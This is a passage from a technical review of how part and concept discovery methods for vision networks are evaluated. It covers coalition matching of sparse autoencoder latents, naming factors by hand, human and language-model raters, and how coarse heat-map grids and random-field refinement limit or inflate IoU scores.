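Coalitions of up to three latents matched the labels better than single latents did for all four types of autoencoder tested. As with the longer formulas of Mu and Andreas, part of this gain is automatic. Comparing the algorithm with a simple coalition of the k latents with the highest individual scores is more informative. For one autoencoder trained on COCO with 2,048 latents, the simple coalition scored 0.16 at k = 10, while the algorithm scored 0.40. The algorithm does better because it looks for latents that complement each other, while the simple version collects redundant ones.

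Coalition size is worth reporting next to the score. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five, and a few needed more than ten. They suggest that the autoencoder hasn't properly learned an attribute that needs so many. It would also help to report how many labels share a latent. Klotz and colleagues point out that "yellow head" and "yellow throat" could reasonably share a latent for yellow, but in the cow example, "torso" and "legs" shared C because the method had failed to separate them.

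### Larger dictionaries match better by chance

The more latents a dictionary has, the more likely one is to agree with a label by accident. Klotz and colleagues measured this using untrained autoencoders with random weights. As the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, matching scores rose steadily for both single latents and coalitions, on both datasets and with both image networks. Coalitions have far more opportunities for lucky matches, since there are about 340,000 ways to choose three latents from 128 and about 11 billion ways to choose three from 4,096, though the step-by-step search tries only a small fraction of these combinations.

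Klotz and colleagues run the same matching on an untrained autoencoder and subtract its score, so the corrected score no longer rises automatically with the autoencoder's size. On the bird attributes, using CLIP embeddings, the corrected score peaked at 256 latents for one type of autoencoder and at 512 for another, then declined. It kept rising up to 2,048 latents for a third type and up to 4,096 for the fourth. A higher corrected score still shows only a statistical match, so they also edited images to see whether the matched latents responded.

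Pardyl and colleagues subtract no such baseline, though their dictionaries range from 768 to 49,152 concepts. Their limit of 16 concepts per image offers some protection, because locality uses the best match within one image and so has at most 16 candidates, however large the dictionary is. Without the limit, using CFM's full dictionary and original protocol, they reproduced its published locality of 44.3%, which is higher than DisParQ's 36.4% and almost twice the 22.9% in the table above. The image crop and scoring grid also changed, so the number of candidates explains only an unknown share of the difference.

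## Naming factors by hand from a few images

For cows and horses, Collins and colleagues named the factors by hand instead of using the coverage rule. They factorized the photographs of each class with k = 3 and looked at the heat maps of five photographs out of about 140 to decide which factor matched the head, which the neck and torso, and which the legs. They then applied these names to the whole image set and measured the overlap with the part masks.

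In semi-automatic labelling, a person names each factor from a few images and the factorization outlines the corresponding regions, so the manual work hardly grows with the number of photographs.

### The cow and horse scores

Collins and colleagues compare their results with three supervised methods. The strongest is the compositional model, which has built-in assumptions about the size, hierarchy and symmetry of parts. The other two are simpler. "Part boxes" predicts a box around each part and keeps whatever lies inside both the box and a mask of the whole animal. "Part templates" does the same with the best of ten part shapes learned beforehand. All scores are IoU in percent:

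| Method | Cow head | Cow neck + torso | Cow leg | Horse head | Horse neck + torso | Horse leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part boxes | 26.8 | 53.8 | 11.2 | 37.3 | 60.4 | 27.5 |
| Part templates | 33.2 | 56.7 | 11.3 | 41.8 | 63.3 | 21.4 |
| Compositional model | 41.6 | 61.0 | 31.0 | 47.2 | 66.7 | 38.2 |
| Deep Feature Factorization | 40.5 | 59.5 | 21.6 | 28.9 | 54.8 | 28.9 |
| The same, refined | 45.2 | 58.9 | 24.6 | 31.1 | 53.2 | 28.8 |

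On cows, the factorization comes within 1.5 points of the compositional model for the head and for the neck and torso, but falls 9 points behind on the legs. On horses, it trails by 18 points on the head, 12 on the neck and torso, and 9 on the legs. Refinement, which uses a random field to fit the heat maps to edges in the photograph, raises the score for the cow's head to 45.2, the only one of the six part scores that beats the compositional model. It lowers three of the other five.

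Collins and colleagues conclude that their method compares favourably with the supervised ones. That is fair for cows, where it beats both simpler methods on every part, but on horses it scores below both on the head and on the neck and torso. Averaged over the six parts, the unrefined factorization scores 39.0, about the same as part templates (38.0) and well below the compositional model (47.6). This is still a good result for a method that learned nothing from part masks.

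Small gaps in the table, such as the one-point gap on the cow's head, can't rank the methods, and the refined method's lead of 3.6 points is weak evidence too. The methods may not have been tested on the same photographs. Collins and colleagues copied the supervised scores from the paper that introduced the compositional model. They removed photographs with truncated or difficult objects from their own set, but don't mention whether the earlier paper did. If it kept them, the supervised methods had a harder test. The factorization also had the advantage of being scored on the same photographs its factors were fitted to, whereas supervised methods are normally tested on photographs they weren't trained on.

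The drop from cows to horses is harder to explain. The compositional model does better on horses for all three parts, so horses are probably not harder to segment in general. The fixed mask size could be responsible. If horse heads filled 7.5% of the pixels, a mask covering a quarter of the pixels could not score above 30%, and 28.9% would be close to the maximum. The network and the measure may also matter. Cho, Krähenbühl and Ramanathan, in *PartDistillation*, reprint the clustering scores that Choudhury and colleagues obtained for Deep Feature Factorization with a different network. Those scores are slightly higher for horses than for cows on normalized mutual information (14.4% against 12.7%) and clearly higher on the adjusted Rand index (32.3% against 23.3%). The near-tie with the compositional model on cows may therefore depend partly on the class and the measure.

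### What five photographs can establish

Suppose a factor marks the head in 80% of the photographs and something else in the other 20%. The chance that five random photographs include no failure is 0.8⁵ = 0.33, so about one time in three, a person naming the factor from five photographs would see it mark the head in all of them. The table extends the calculation to the numbers of images in some other studies described below. Its last column gives the failure rate at which a sample of that size would still include no failures 5% of the time.

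| Images viewed | Chance of seeing no failure if 20% fail | Failure rate compatible with a clean sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | up to 45% |
| 7 | 0.21 | up to 35% |
| 9 | 0.13 | up to 28% |
| 15 | 0.04 | up to 18% |

The calculation assumes that the photographs are a random sample. Collins and colleagues don't explain how they picked their five, and choosing clear examples would hide more failures than a random sample would. Their figure does show failures, one for each of six classes, including cows.

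Finding the right name is much easier than estimating how often it applies. With the same factor, 94% of the time at least three of five random photographs show the head, so a majority vote would usually produce the name "head". The IoU covers the whole set, so any failures among the remaining 135 or so photographs lower it. Five photographs were probably enough for the published cow and horse scores.

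Five images are not enough for someone who uses the method as a labelling tool, because they have no part masks and so cannot use IoU to find the failures. If a factor fails in 20% of 140 photographs, 28 masks are wrong, and a sample of five would include none of them about a third of the time. The user would need to look at 14 photographs to have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure.

Someone who names a factor from five photographs can also miss its second meaning. In the motorbike set, one factor at k = 4 picks out people, who appear in 60% of the photographs, so a sample of five would almost certainly include some. If something appears in 5% of the photographs, a sample of five would miss it 77% of the time.

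### Three names for three factors

There were as many factors as labels. If each name goes to one factor, there are only six ways to assign them, which leaves little room for tuning the names to improve the score. The classes and part groups also do not appear to have been chosen to improve the score, since cows and horses were the classes with supervised part scores.

The choice of k allowed further freedom. Collins and colleagues report hand-named scores only for k = 3, and scores for k = 2 or 4 would be useful too. Three factors don't always divide an animal into head, torso and legs. For cats at k = 3, for example, the automatic rule gave two factors nearly the same list of head parts and labelled the third "torso". A person using the names "head", "neck and torso" and "leg" would have had no good factor for the legs. Cows and horses may suit this procedure unusually well, or the automatic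 labels may make the other classes look worse than they are.

It is hard to tell which, because no class has both kinds of label. Scoring cows both ways would have shown how much the method of naming matters. Reporting the IoU of every factor with every part would have shown this too, and would take only nine numbers for three factors and three parts. The name "head" fits a factor with an IoU of 40% on the head and 5% on the neck and torso better than one with 40% and 35%.

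### The case for naming by hand

The main attraction of naming factors by hand is that it takes little work. Naming three factors from five photographs means looking at 15 heat maps. Outlining the same three parts in 140 photographs would mean drawing up to 420 regions, many of them in several pieces, such as a cow's four legs.

Unlike the coverage rule, hand naming also keeps the annotations out of the matching. The namer looks only at heat maps, so they can't, for example, add "nose" and "eye" to a head factor just because a large mask happens to contain them, and a wrong name usually lowers the score. This protection depends on keeping naming separate from scoring, but Collins and colleagues had the masks as well as the heat maps, and they don't describe any step that kept the namer from seeing the scores first. This is a small worry with six possible assignments, but it would be a serious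 one with 20 factors and a free choice of words.

The resulting labels would be more useful for some parts than for others. If precision and recall are equal, both are 2J/(1 + J), where J is the IoU. For the cow's neck and torso that is 75%, so those labels might do as a first draft for an annotator to correct. For the legs it is 35%, so about two thirds of the pixels in the mask would be wrong. The heat maps and the threshold limit these figures much more than the naming does.

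### Ratings by several people

People may read the same heat map differently, and the person who built the method is not a neutral judge, so several studies have used outside raters.

Bau and colleagues hired raters on Mechanical Turk to check the labels that Network Dissection gives to single units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. For each unit, a rater saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of those regions. The phrase was either Network Dissection's label or a description that a person had written for an earlier study. In the last convolutional layer, conv5, raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of the automatic labels. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human descriptions but only 37% of the automatic labels, because Broden's colours and textures were too limited to describe most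 of the units well.

The conv5 percentages cover only the 194 of the layer's 256 units whose human descriptions a first group of raters had accepted. A second group rated the same descriptions and accepted 91% of them. Choosing units this way favours the human descriptions and leaves out the units that people found hardest to describe. Raters accepted the automatic labels for about 138 units, or 54% of the whole layer. The 9% of human descriptions that passed the first round but failed the second also gives an idea of how much raters vary.

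Fifteen images are better than five, but these were the 15 that activated the unit most strongly. A unit might respond most strongly to lamps but also respond to any bright, round object at lower activations that are still included in its mask. The label "lamp" would then pass the human test but score poorly on IoU.

Cho and colleagues ask raters to judge how consistent each discovered part is, without naming it. For each part, they sample nine images, highlight the part's mask in each, and arrange the images in a grid. The rater gives the largest number of images in which the mask marks the same part of the object, on a scale from 3 to 9. Raters don't have to draw outlines, so the method works for classes that have no part annotations. Covering 10,000 object classes with eight parts each takes 80,000 grids.

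This allowed a comparison that part masks could not have provided. Cho and colleagues rated their own method and a supervised one trained on PartImageNet, using 300 classes related to those in PartImageNet and 300 unrelated ones. Their method did about equally well on both groups, while the supervised method did worse on the unrelated classes. Nine images give only a rough estimate of any single part's accuracy, since a part that is right 80% of the time would often get a 6 or a 9. These errors average out over hundreds of parts, but would not over the six factors that Collins and colleagues named.

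A mask can also get a high rating without an accurate outline. One that covers the head and half the neck in all nine images could get a 9, because it marks the same region every time, so such ratings can supplement IoU but not replace it.

### Predicting where a concept will appear

Pardyl and colleagues tested whether people understand a concept well enough to find it in a new image. They recruited 120 people and compared DisParQ with PIP-Net and CFM on birds, cars and PartImageNet. In each question, participants saw image patches that strongly activate one concept, next to a new image with four lettered regions. They had to pick the region that belonged to the concept, or "none of the above". Each concept was among the four most important to the network's prediction on a random test image, and participants didn't know which method had produced it.

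| Method | All | Birds (CUB) | Cars | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFM | 51.5% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 48.6% |
| PIP-Net | 60.1% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| DisParQ | 69.0% | 65.0% | 72.9% | 69.3% |

Random guessing among the four regions would give 25%, or slightly less if people sometimes chose "none of the above". All three methods score far above that. DisParQ leads on every dataset, though its lead over PIP-Net on birds is not statistically significant.

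The correct answer was the region where the method itself placed the concept, and part annotations were not used. If a concept always marks the boundary between a bird's wing and its back, people can learn to find it even though it matches no part in any dataset. The 69% therefore measures how predictable the concepts are to people, not whether a concept called "wing" covers the wing.

The study has many participants but tests few concepts. Each person answered seven of these questions per method, and there were three versions of the survey, so it covered at most 21 concepts per method. DisParQ has a separate dictionary of 1,024 concepts for each of the three datasets. The statistical tests treat the participants as the sample, so they show that other people would probably answer similarly about the same concepts, but not that the results would hold for other concepts. If accuracy varied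 between concepts with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over 21 concepts would have a standard error of about 5.5 points. DisParQ's lead of 9 points over PIP-Net would then be little more than one standard error of the difference. The study used the same images for all three methods, which should reduce this uncertainty somewhat.

The same participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently each concept showed the same visual feature. DisParQ had the highest average overall, with the largest gap on birds. On PartImageNet, the ratings for all three methods were similarly low, even though participants were 16 points better at locating DisParQ's concepts than PIP-Net's. Ratings and prediction tasks can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same method. Pardyl and colleagues suggest that consistency is harder to judge on such a varied dataset.

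Such studies don't take long. The median participant finished the briefing and all 42 questions in under nine minutes, or about 12 seconds per question. At that pace, someone could name three factors for each of the 16 classes in PASCAL-Part in ten minutes. Naming is harder than choosing from a list, but even if it took five times as long, three independent namers would each need less than an hour. They could work from random photographs, be allowed to answer "none of these", and finish before anyone computed an IoU.

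### Language models that rate and name

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* replaces the human rater with Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model that can also process images. The paper compares ordinary sparse autoencoders with its own version, which takes neighbouring patches into account. The rating works as follows:

1. For each object or scene class in the ADE20K dataset, find the latent in each autoencoder whose activations agree best with the class's masks.
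2. Take the seven held-out images on which this latent is most active overall.
3. Give the model each image beside a copy with the heat map overlaid, but no class name and no information about which autoencoder the latent came from.
4. Have the model write a short description and give two scores from 1 to 10, one for whether the seven regions show the same concept and one for how well the heat map covers it.

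The new autoencoder had higher average scores on both scales for all four types tested, over 1,056 sets of images. The blinding is stricter than in most studies with human raters, and the full instructions are public. Results on an independent measure also improved. For one type of autoencoder, the agreement between the best latent and the class masks rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of what a supervised linear classifier achieved.

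No person rated the same images, so the experiment can't show whether people would agree with the model's ratings. There is also almost no evidence about whether those ratings are repeatable. In a second run of the protocol, on COCO-Stuff, two sets of images were accidentally rated twice, and the scores were identical. The error bars reflect differences between classes, but not between raters or training runs.

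The heat map's score also depends on the model's own description of the latent. Suppose a latent responds only to cows' heads. If the model describes it as "cow's head", the map covers the concept well and can get a 10. If the model describes the same latent as "cow", the map is on the animal but clearly incomplete, which the scoring guide puts at 6 or 7. The coverage rule had a similar problem, since a factor's score depended on whether its label included "torso".

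Akash and colleagues use a language model earlier, to write the names before the factors are learned. For each class, GPT-4o mini writes 25 phrases of two or three words, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. To locate each phrase in an image, a program draws a small red circle at one position at a time, typically on a 7 × 7 grid, and CLIP measures how well each marked copy matches the phrase. The algorithm learns a matrix W from the resulting maps, which stay fixed. To explain a new image, it keeps W and solves for new amounts, which produce the final heat maps. A final map can therefore differ from the CLIP map for the phrase it is named after.

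In their main checks, Akash and colleagues restore the most important concepts one at a time and measure how quickly the classifier's prediction recovers, then remove them and measure how much it worsens. On 500 ImageNet classes, the restoration score was 0.973 and the removal score was 0.902. The removal score fell to 0.507 when ordinary factorization replaced the fixed maps, so the maps do influence which directions the algorithm finds. Swapping the names "pointy ears" and "green eyes" after the fit would change neither score, so these tests can establish that a factor matters to the classifier but not that its name is right.

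Akash and colleagues found wrong names by looking at the heat maps. On photographs of skin lesions, the maps for phrases such as "irregular shape" mostly highlighted the lesion's border and the surrounding skin, and left blank the interior that a dermatologist would examine. With a vision transformer, the map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head and outline, and the map for "cold blooded" covered the rocks and water around a crocodile. The score for restoring concepts was 0.98 in both cases, slightly higher than on the ordinary photographs where the names seemed to fit. The removal score fell to 0.418 for the lesions and 0.02 for the transformer, but the second figure is hard to interpret because the transformer's classification token still carried information from the original image.

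Part masks would test at least some of these names more directly. PASCAL-Part has masks for cats' ears and eyes, so the maps for "pointy ears" and "green eyes" could each be scored against both sets of masks. If the names are right, each map should overlap more with the part it is named after than with the other.

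## How coarse heat maps lower the score

Collins and colleagues describe their heat maps as blobs that don't line up perfectly with the region of interest, because the activations of deep layers have a low resolution. So even a factor that responds to exactly one part can have a mask of the wrong shape. The loss in IoU depends mostly on the size of the part.

### Small grids and large receptive fields

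The four pooling steps that shrink VGG-19's grid to 14 × 14 reduce the computation in later layers. They also let small filters combine information from distant places in the image, which a classifier needs to recognise something as large as a cow. But each cell of the grid then covers 16 × 16 pixels, and a factor has only one number for all 256 of them. A vision transformer's grid is coarse from the start. The DINOv2 model that Pardyl and colleagues use cuts a 224-pixel image into patches 14 pixels wide, so every layer has a 16 × 16 grid.

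A cell's receptive field, the region of pixels that can influence it, extends far beyond the cell itself. Each 3 × 3 filter in the layers below widens the field by two grid steps. Each pooling layer widens it by one grid step and then doubles the length of a step. In VGG-19 the receptive field is 5 pixels wide at the end of the first block, and 14, 48, 116 and 252 pixels wide at the ends of the next four. The last of these, at conv5_4, is wider than the whole photograph, although pixels near its centre usually have much more influence than those near its edge. In a transformer, attention gives every token access to the entire image. Pardyl and colleagues acknowledge that the region assigned to a concept therefore doesn't establish which pixels caused it.

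Cells next to a part can thus respond to it as well. Suppose a part fills exactly 4 × 4 cells, and the factor is also active in the one-cell-wide ring around them. The mask then has 36 cells and an IoU of 16/36 = 0.44. If the part fills a single cell, a ring of the same width lowers the IoU to 1/9 = 0.11.

Large receptive fields can also change which patterns a method finds. Choudhury and colleagues clustered the foreground features from several layers of VGG-19 into four groups. Where receptive fields covered two or more parts, the groups sometimes followed the borders between regions instead of the parts. Such a group would overlap slightly with several parts and match none of them.

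### The best score for whole cells

The grid limits the score even if no neighbouring cell responds. Applying the cut-off before enlarging the heat map produces masks made of whole cells. A square part 16 pixels wide can fill one cell of the 14 × 14 grid exactly, and its IoU can then reach 1. If the part is centred on the corner where four cells meet, each cell contains a quarter of it. A mask of all four cells then has an IoU of 256/1,024 = 0.25, and a mask of fewer cells has a lower IoU. Shifting the part from exact alignment by only a quarter of a cell in both directions lowers the limit to 0.39.

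Larger parts lose less, because a smaller share of their area lies near the border. A 64-pixel square offset by half a cell in both directions touches 25 cells. Nine lie entirely inside it, twelve are half inside, and the four corner cells are a quarter inside. The best mask leaves out the corners, which gives an intersection of 3,840 pixels, a union of 5,632 and an IoU of 0.68.

The limit depends only on the part's width in cells:

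| Width in cells | Width on a 14 × 14 grid | Width on a 28 × 28 grid | Highest IoU, offset by half a cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 pixels | 8 pixels | 0.25 |
| 2 | 32 pixels | 16 pixels | 0.50 |
| 4 | 64 pixels | 32 pixels | 0.68 |
| 8 | 128 pixels | 64 pixels | 0.81 |

Doubling the resolution of the grid moves a part down one row. This raises the score by 0.25 for a 16-pixel part and by 0.13 for a 64-pixel part.

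Thin parts get low scores even when they are long. Suppose a cow's leg is 12 pixels wide and 64 pixels long, with its ends on cell borders. If it lies within one column of 16-pixel cells, its IoU can't exceed 12/16 = 0.75. If it runs along the border between two columns, the limit is 12/32 = 0.38. This is one more reason to expect lower scores for legs than for torsos, regardless of what the network has learned.

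### What bilinear interpolation changes

Collins and colleagues enlarge their heat maps to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation. Each pixel gets a weighted average of the values at the four nearest cell centres, with more weight on nearer centres. Halfway between the centres of a cell with value 4 and a neighbour with value 0, the enlarged map has the value 2. The enlarged map is smooth, but interpolation adds no detail, because all 50,176 values are calculated from the original 196 without using the photograph.

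It does allow the edge of a mask to fall inside a cell, so a mask can exceed the limits in the table above. Whether it does depends on the cut-off. Take the 16-pixel part again, and suppose that every cell it touches has the same activation while all others have zero:

| Position of the part | Whole cells | Interpolated, cut at 50% of the peak | Interpolated, cut at 90% of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
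| Fills one cell | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Centred where four cells meet | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

The strict cut-off works well for the second position because the enlarged map has a plateau between the four cell centres that happens to coincide with the part. For the first position, the same cut-off leaves only a tiny spot in the middle. A factor's photographs will contain parts in both positions, and a single cut-off must apply to all of them.

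The activations probably differ too. If they are proportional to the share of the part in each cell, the part that fills one cell produces an activation of 4, while the part at the corner produces four activations of 1. With a cut-off of 2, the second part gets no mask.

### The aeroplane wheels

At k = 3, the aeroplane factor that consistently marks the wheels has an IoU of only 2%. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the coarse heat map, whose blobs are much wider than the wheels, but the 75th-percentile rule alone could keep the score that low. The coarse grid also limits the score, but probably to something above 2%.

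Suppose a photograph shows three wheels, each 8 pixels across. Treated as squares, they cover 192 pixels in total. If each wheel lies inside one cell, a mask of those three cells covers 768 pixels and has an IoU of 192/768 = 0.25. If each wheel lies across four cells, a mask of all twelve has an IoU of 0.06. Both are well above the reported 2%, whereas a mask covering a quarter of the image's pixels has an IoU of at most 192/12,544 = 0.015.

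With wheels of this size, a finer grid would hardly have helped unless the cut-off had also changed. An easy way to test the two explanations against each other would be to keep only the top 2% of the heat map, or about four cells per photograph. If the strongest cells do lie on the wheels, the IoU should rise several times over. So far, the only evidence that they do comes from looking at heat maps.

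### Refinement with a random field

To sharpen the outlines, Collins and colleagues also process their heat maps with a dense conditional random field (CRF). It chooses a label xᵢ for every pixel i so as to make a total cost small:

E(x) = Σᵢ ψᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ ψᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The first sum penalizes labels that disagree with the enlarged heat map. The second penalizes different labels for pixels that look alike, and "dense" means that the pairs include pixels that aren't neighbours. Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so Collins and colleagues use an approximation that gives each pixel a probability for each label and updates it repeatedly:

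1. Average the probabilities of other pixels, with more weight on similar ones.
2. Combine the average with the pixel's own value in the heat map.
3. Rescale the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The averaging uses a guided filter, which smooths the heat map while preserving the edges of the photograph. If a blob spills from an elephant onto the sky, the sky pixels inside the blob lose probability because they resemble the sky pixels outside it, where the heat map is low. Elephant pixels outside the blob gain probability because they resemble those inside it.

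The table shows the effect on the five iCoseg sets at k = 1, where the single factor has to match the whole object. The last column gives the best of the three earlier methods in the comparison. All figures are IoU in percent:

| Image set | Unrefined | Refined | Gain | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants | 65 | 76 | 11 | 75 |
| Taj Mahal | 41 | 51 | 10 | 91 |
| Pyramids | 57 | 70 | 13 | 57 |
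| Gymnast | 43 | 52 | 9 | 94 |
| Statue of Liberty | 49 | 62 | 13 | 94 |

The average rises from 51% to 62%. Refinement comes before the cut-off, so the percentile rule should still give masks of about the same total area. Most of the gain, then, probably comes from better outlines.

For the six cow and horse parts, the average gain is only 1.3 points. A likely reason is that an elephant's outline usually follows an edge in the photograph, while the border between a horse's head and neck often doesn't. Where a horse has a uniform brown coat, the filter can spread a correct head mask down the neck. Refinement also made little difference to the boxes around objects in PASCAL VOC 2007. The share of correct boxes rose from 42.87% to 43.51%, with losses for birds and cats and gains for cars and televisions. A box counts as correct at an IoU of 0.5, so small improvements in the outline rarely change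 whether it counts.

### Whose quality the refined score measures

A refined score depends on both the heat map and the filter. In the elephant photographs, the network supplies a rough location but much of the outline comes from the filter, so the 11-point gain is not evidence that the network represents the outline of an elephant.

On the gymnast photographs, an unsupervised method scores 94% in the table using only image cues, without a trained classifier. It relies on surface features, measures of what stands out, and correspondences based on local image gradients. Its score is 42 points higher than the refined factor's, but this does not show that it contains a better concept of a gymnast.

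The refined score is the relevant one for someone who wants a labelling tool, because they will use the refined masks. The unrefined score is safer for a claim about the network, though the network's coarse grid lowers it. Applying the same filter to a plain blob in the centre of each photograph would help. If the blob also gained 11 points on the elephants, the gain would have little to do with the factor.

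Other methods add image cues during training. Choudhury and colleagues penalize parts whose pixels differ in colour, because low-resolution features don't follow the boundaries in an image. Without this penalty, foreground NMI fell from 46.0% to 38.5% on birds and from 44.8% to 31.3% on DeepFashion, a set of clothing photographs. They concede that some parts, such as car wheels and striped clothes, don't have a uniform appearance.

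In *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints*, Xia, Wu and colleagues enlarge their feature map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation because they consider it too coarse for part masks. They then compare the vector at each pixel with a learned descriptor for each part. Because the comparison is a dot product, enlarging the raw similarity scores instead would put the border between two parts in the same place. To get better outlines, Xia and colleagues train the descriptors to help restore hidden patches of the image. With 50 parts on PartImageNet, removing the restoration objective lowered NMI from 55.1% to 22.3%, and the masks no longer had clear borders. This is a good way to build a part segmenter, but the parts reflect the new training as well as the original network's features.

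*CFM* uses a second network for a similar purpose. It averages CLIP's noisy patch features across patches that are related according to DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. A small convolutional layer learns to predict which patches to average. The grid stays the same size, but the concept maps become more coherent, and some of this coherence comes from DINO instead of CLIP.

The smoothing doesn't guarantee a better part score. Pardyl and colleagues trained DisParQ on ordinary CLIP features and on features smoothed in this way. Mean IoU on PartImageNet was 31.0% with the ordinary features and 24.7% with the smoothed ones. Locality, the best IoU between a part and any concept in the same image, was about the same (29.9% and 28.7%). The two CLIP encoders had different training data and each configuration ran once, so the smoothing may not have caused the drop.

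### Learned upsamplers

A learned upsampler increases the resolution of the feature map itself, using the photograph as a guide. DisParQ uses one called AnyUp to go from DINOv2's 16 × 16 grid to 32 × 32, which reduces the cell width from 14 pixels to 7. AnyUp mixes the original feature vectors to produce each new one, and the photograph influences the mix, so a cell on the border between a bird and the sky can get a vector that is mostly bird or mostly sky.

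The question about the random field also applies to AnyUp. The feature values come from DINOv2, but where they go on the finer grid depends on the photograph and on AnyUp's training. If a concept's map follows the edge of a wing, DINOv2 may have contributed only the rough location.

Pardyl and colleagues measured the effect on part scores by training DisParQ with AnyUp, with bilinear interpolation, and without any enlargement. The figures are averages over three runs on PartImageNet, in percent:

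| Features | Mean IoU | Locality | Consistency | Foreground purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyUp, 32 × 32 | 34.6 | 34.7 | 14.9 | 77.1 |
| Bilinear, 32 × 32 | 33.2 | 33.2 | 15.1 | 79.1 |
| Original, 16 × 16 | 34.2 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 70.5 |

AnyUp beats bilinear interpolation by about 1.4 points on mean IoU and 1.5 on locality, but has lower purity. Compared with no enlargement, it gains only 0.4 points on mean IoU, which is less than the variation between runs. Pardyl and colleagues call the scores of the two upsampling methods broadly comparable and prefer AnyUp for its slightly more detailed maps. They retrained the concepts in each case, so the experiment measures the effect on the whole method, not just the effect of sharper outlines.

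These small differences suggest that the grid isn't the main limit on DisParQ's scores on PartImageNet, where the parts are fairly large, such as heads and bodies. The grid could matter much more for smaller parts, such as the eyes, horns and hooves in PASCAL-Part.

The choice of upsampler could still affect close comparisons. In the seven-method table, DisParQ and PIP-Net used AnyUp, while ProtoQuant and the three newly trained autoencoders used bilinear interpolation to upsample their maps from 16 × 16 to 32 × 32. DisParQ led ProtoQuant by 2.2 points on mean IoU, not much more than the 1.4 points that AnyUp added to DisParQ. Its lead on locality was 18 points, far too large to come from the upsampler.

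A larger input image gives a finer grid more directly, because the network computes a separate feature vector for each smaller piece of the object. PDiscoFormer, a part discovery method trained with class labels, takes bird photographs of 518 × 518 pixels, which gives a 37 × 37 grid. With 16 parts, its keypoint error was 2.87%, compared with 9.36% for DisParQ. Pardyl and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the larger images and partly to PDiscoFormer's separate background channel, which concentrates its parts on the bird, so the contribution of resolution alone is unknown.

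### The two localities of CFM

CFM's released dictionary has a locality of 44.3% under its original protocol but 22.9% in the seven-method table. The original protocol used a centre crop, a 14 × 14 grid and all concepts. For the table, Pardyl and colleagues resized the whole image to a square, used a 28 × 28 grid, and kept only the 16 strongest concepts in each image.

Several things changed at once, and it would be natural to suspect the grid. But Pardyl and colleagues also scored CFM with more concepts per image under the new protocol, which makes it possible to separate most of the effect:

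| Protocol | Concepts kept per image | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| Centre crop, 14 × 14 | All | 44.3% |
| Resized image, 28 × 28 | 128 | 41.7% |
| Resized image, 28 × 28 | 64 | 38.8% |
| Resized image, 28 × 28 | 32 | 29.9% |
| Resized image, 28 × 28 | 16 | 22.9% |

About 85 concepts are active in an average image, so a limit of 128 removes few of them. Lowering the limit from 128 to 16 accounts for 18.8 of the 21.4 points. The crop and the grid together account for most of the remaining 2.6 points, though their individual effects could have been larger and partly cancelled out.

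Which method scores higher depends on the concept limit. With 16 concepts, DisParQ's locality of 36.4% is well above CFM's, but with 64 or more, CFM scores higher on the same grid. The limit keeps the number of candidates equal, but it also discards most of what CFM's dictionary contains for each image.

### Scores that tolerate coarse maps

One remedy is to coarsen the annotations as well. For purity, clustering scores and part retrieval, Pardyl and colleagues give each grid cell the part label that covers most of it. A concept that picks out the right cells can then get a perfect score, but small parts disappear. An 8-pixel wheel fills at most a quarter of a 16-pixel cell, so the cell becomes "body" or "background" and the evaluation no longer tests for wheels. The number of test cases can also depend on the grid. The retrieval test requires a part to cover at least two cells, which leaves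 3,524 regions on a 32 × 32 grid and 3,466 on a 28 × 28 grid.

Another remedy, used in CFM's metrics, is to widen each part mask with a 3 × 3 maximum filter, so that a map that spills slightly over the edge is penalized less. The added border hardly matters at full image resolution, where it is one pixel wide, but on the scoring grid it is one cell wide and can give an accurate map a lower IoU than one that is too wide. A part of 4 × 4 cells becomes 6 × 6, so a map that covers exactly the original 16 cells scores 0.44, while one that is a cell too wide on every side scores 1. For a part of one cell, the exact map scores 0.11. Leaving the border cells out of the count would tolerate the spill without penalizing accurate maps.

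A keypoint window gives up on outlines altogether. Pardyl and colleagues use such a test, adapted from PIP-Net, on the bird photographs of CUB:

1. For each concept, take up to ten images in which its peak activation is highest.
2. Centre a window of 32 × 32 pixels on the peak in each image.
3. For each part, compute how often the window contains the part's keypoint, counting only images where the part is visible.
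4. Keep the highest of these shares as the concept's purity, and average over the concepts.

DisParQ scores 54.5% on this test, compared with 37.3% for the first stage of PIP-Net. The window is about two cells wide on a 14 × 14 grid, so a coarse blob can still pass if its peak is in the right place. A test like this would suit the aeroplane factor, whose peaks may well lie on the wheels. But separate concepts for a bird's beak and its whole head could get the same purity. Several keypoints on a bird's head can also fall inside one window, and the ten strongest images are the most favourable ones.

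The next section covers another approach, which trains a regressor on part annotations to turn a coarse response into a box around the part.

Another option is to keep ordinary IoU and report the grid's limit next to it. To compute the limit for dataset-wide IoU, one finds the share of each cell that lies on the part, sorts the cells of all images from the highest share to the lowest, and adds them to the mask in that order until the IoU stops rising. This requires only the part masks and the size of the grid. The limit is the highest score that a mask made of whole cells can reach, so an interpolated mask can sometimes exceed it. If the limit for aeroplane wheels were 0.15, a score of 0.13 would be close to the best that whole cells allow, but the coarse grid alone would not explain a score of 0.02.

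## When the annotation is coarser than the factor, or lacks its name

If a factor marks something the annotators never outlined, a sharper heat map won't make it match an annotation. For the motorbike photographs in PASCAL-Part, the automatic rule labeled two of the three factors at k = 3 "wheel", with IoUs of 30% and 29%. Collins and colleagues looked at the heat maps and saw that one factor marks the top of the wheels and the other the bottom. PASCAL-Part has outlines only for whole wheels, so it has no label that fits either factor.

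### Two halves of a wheel

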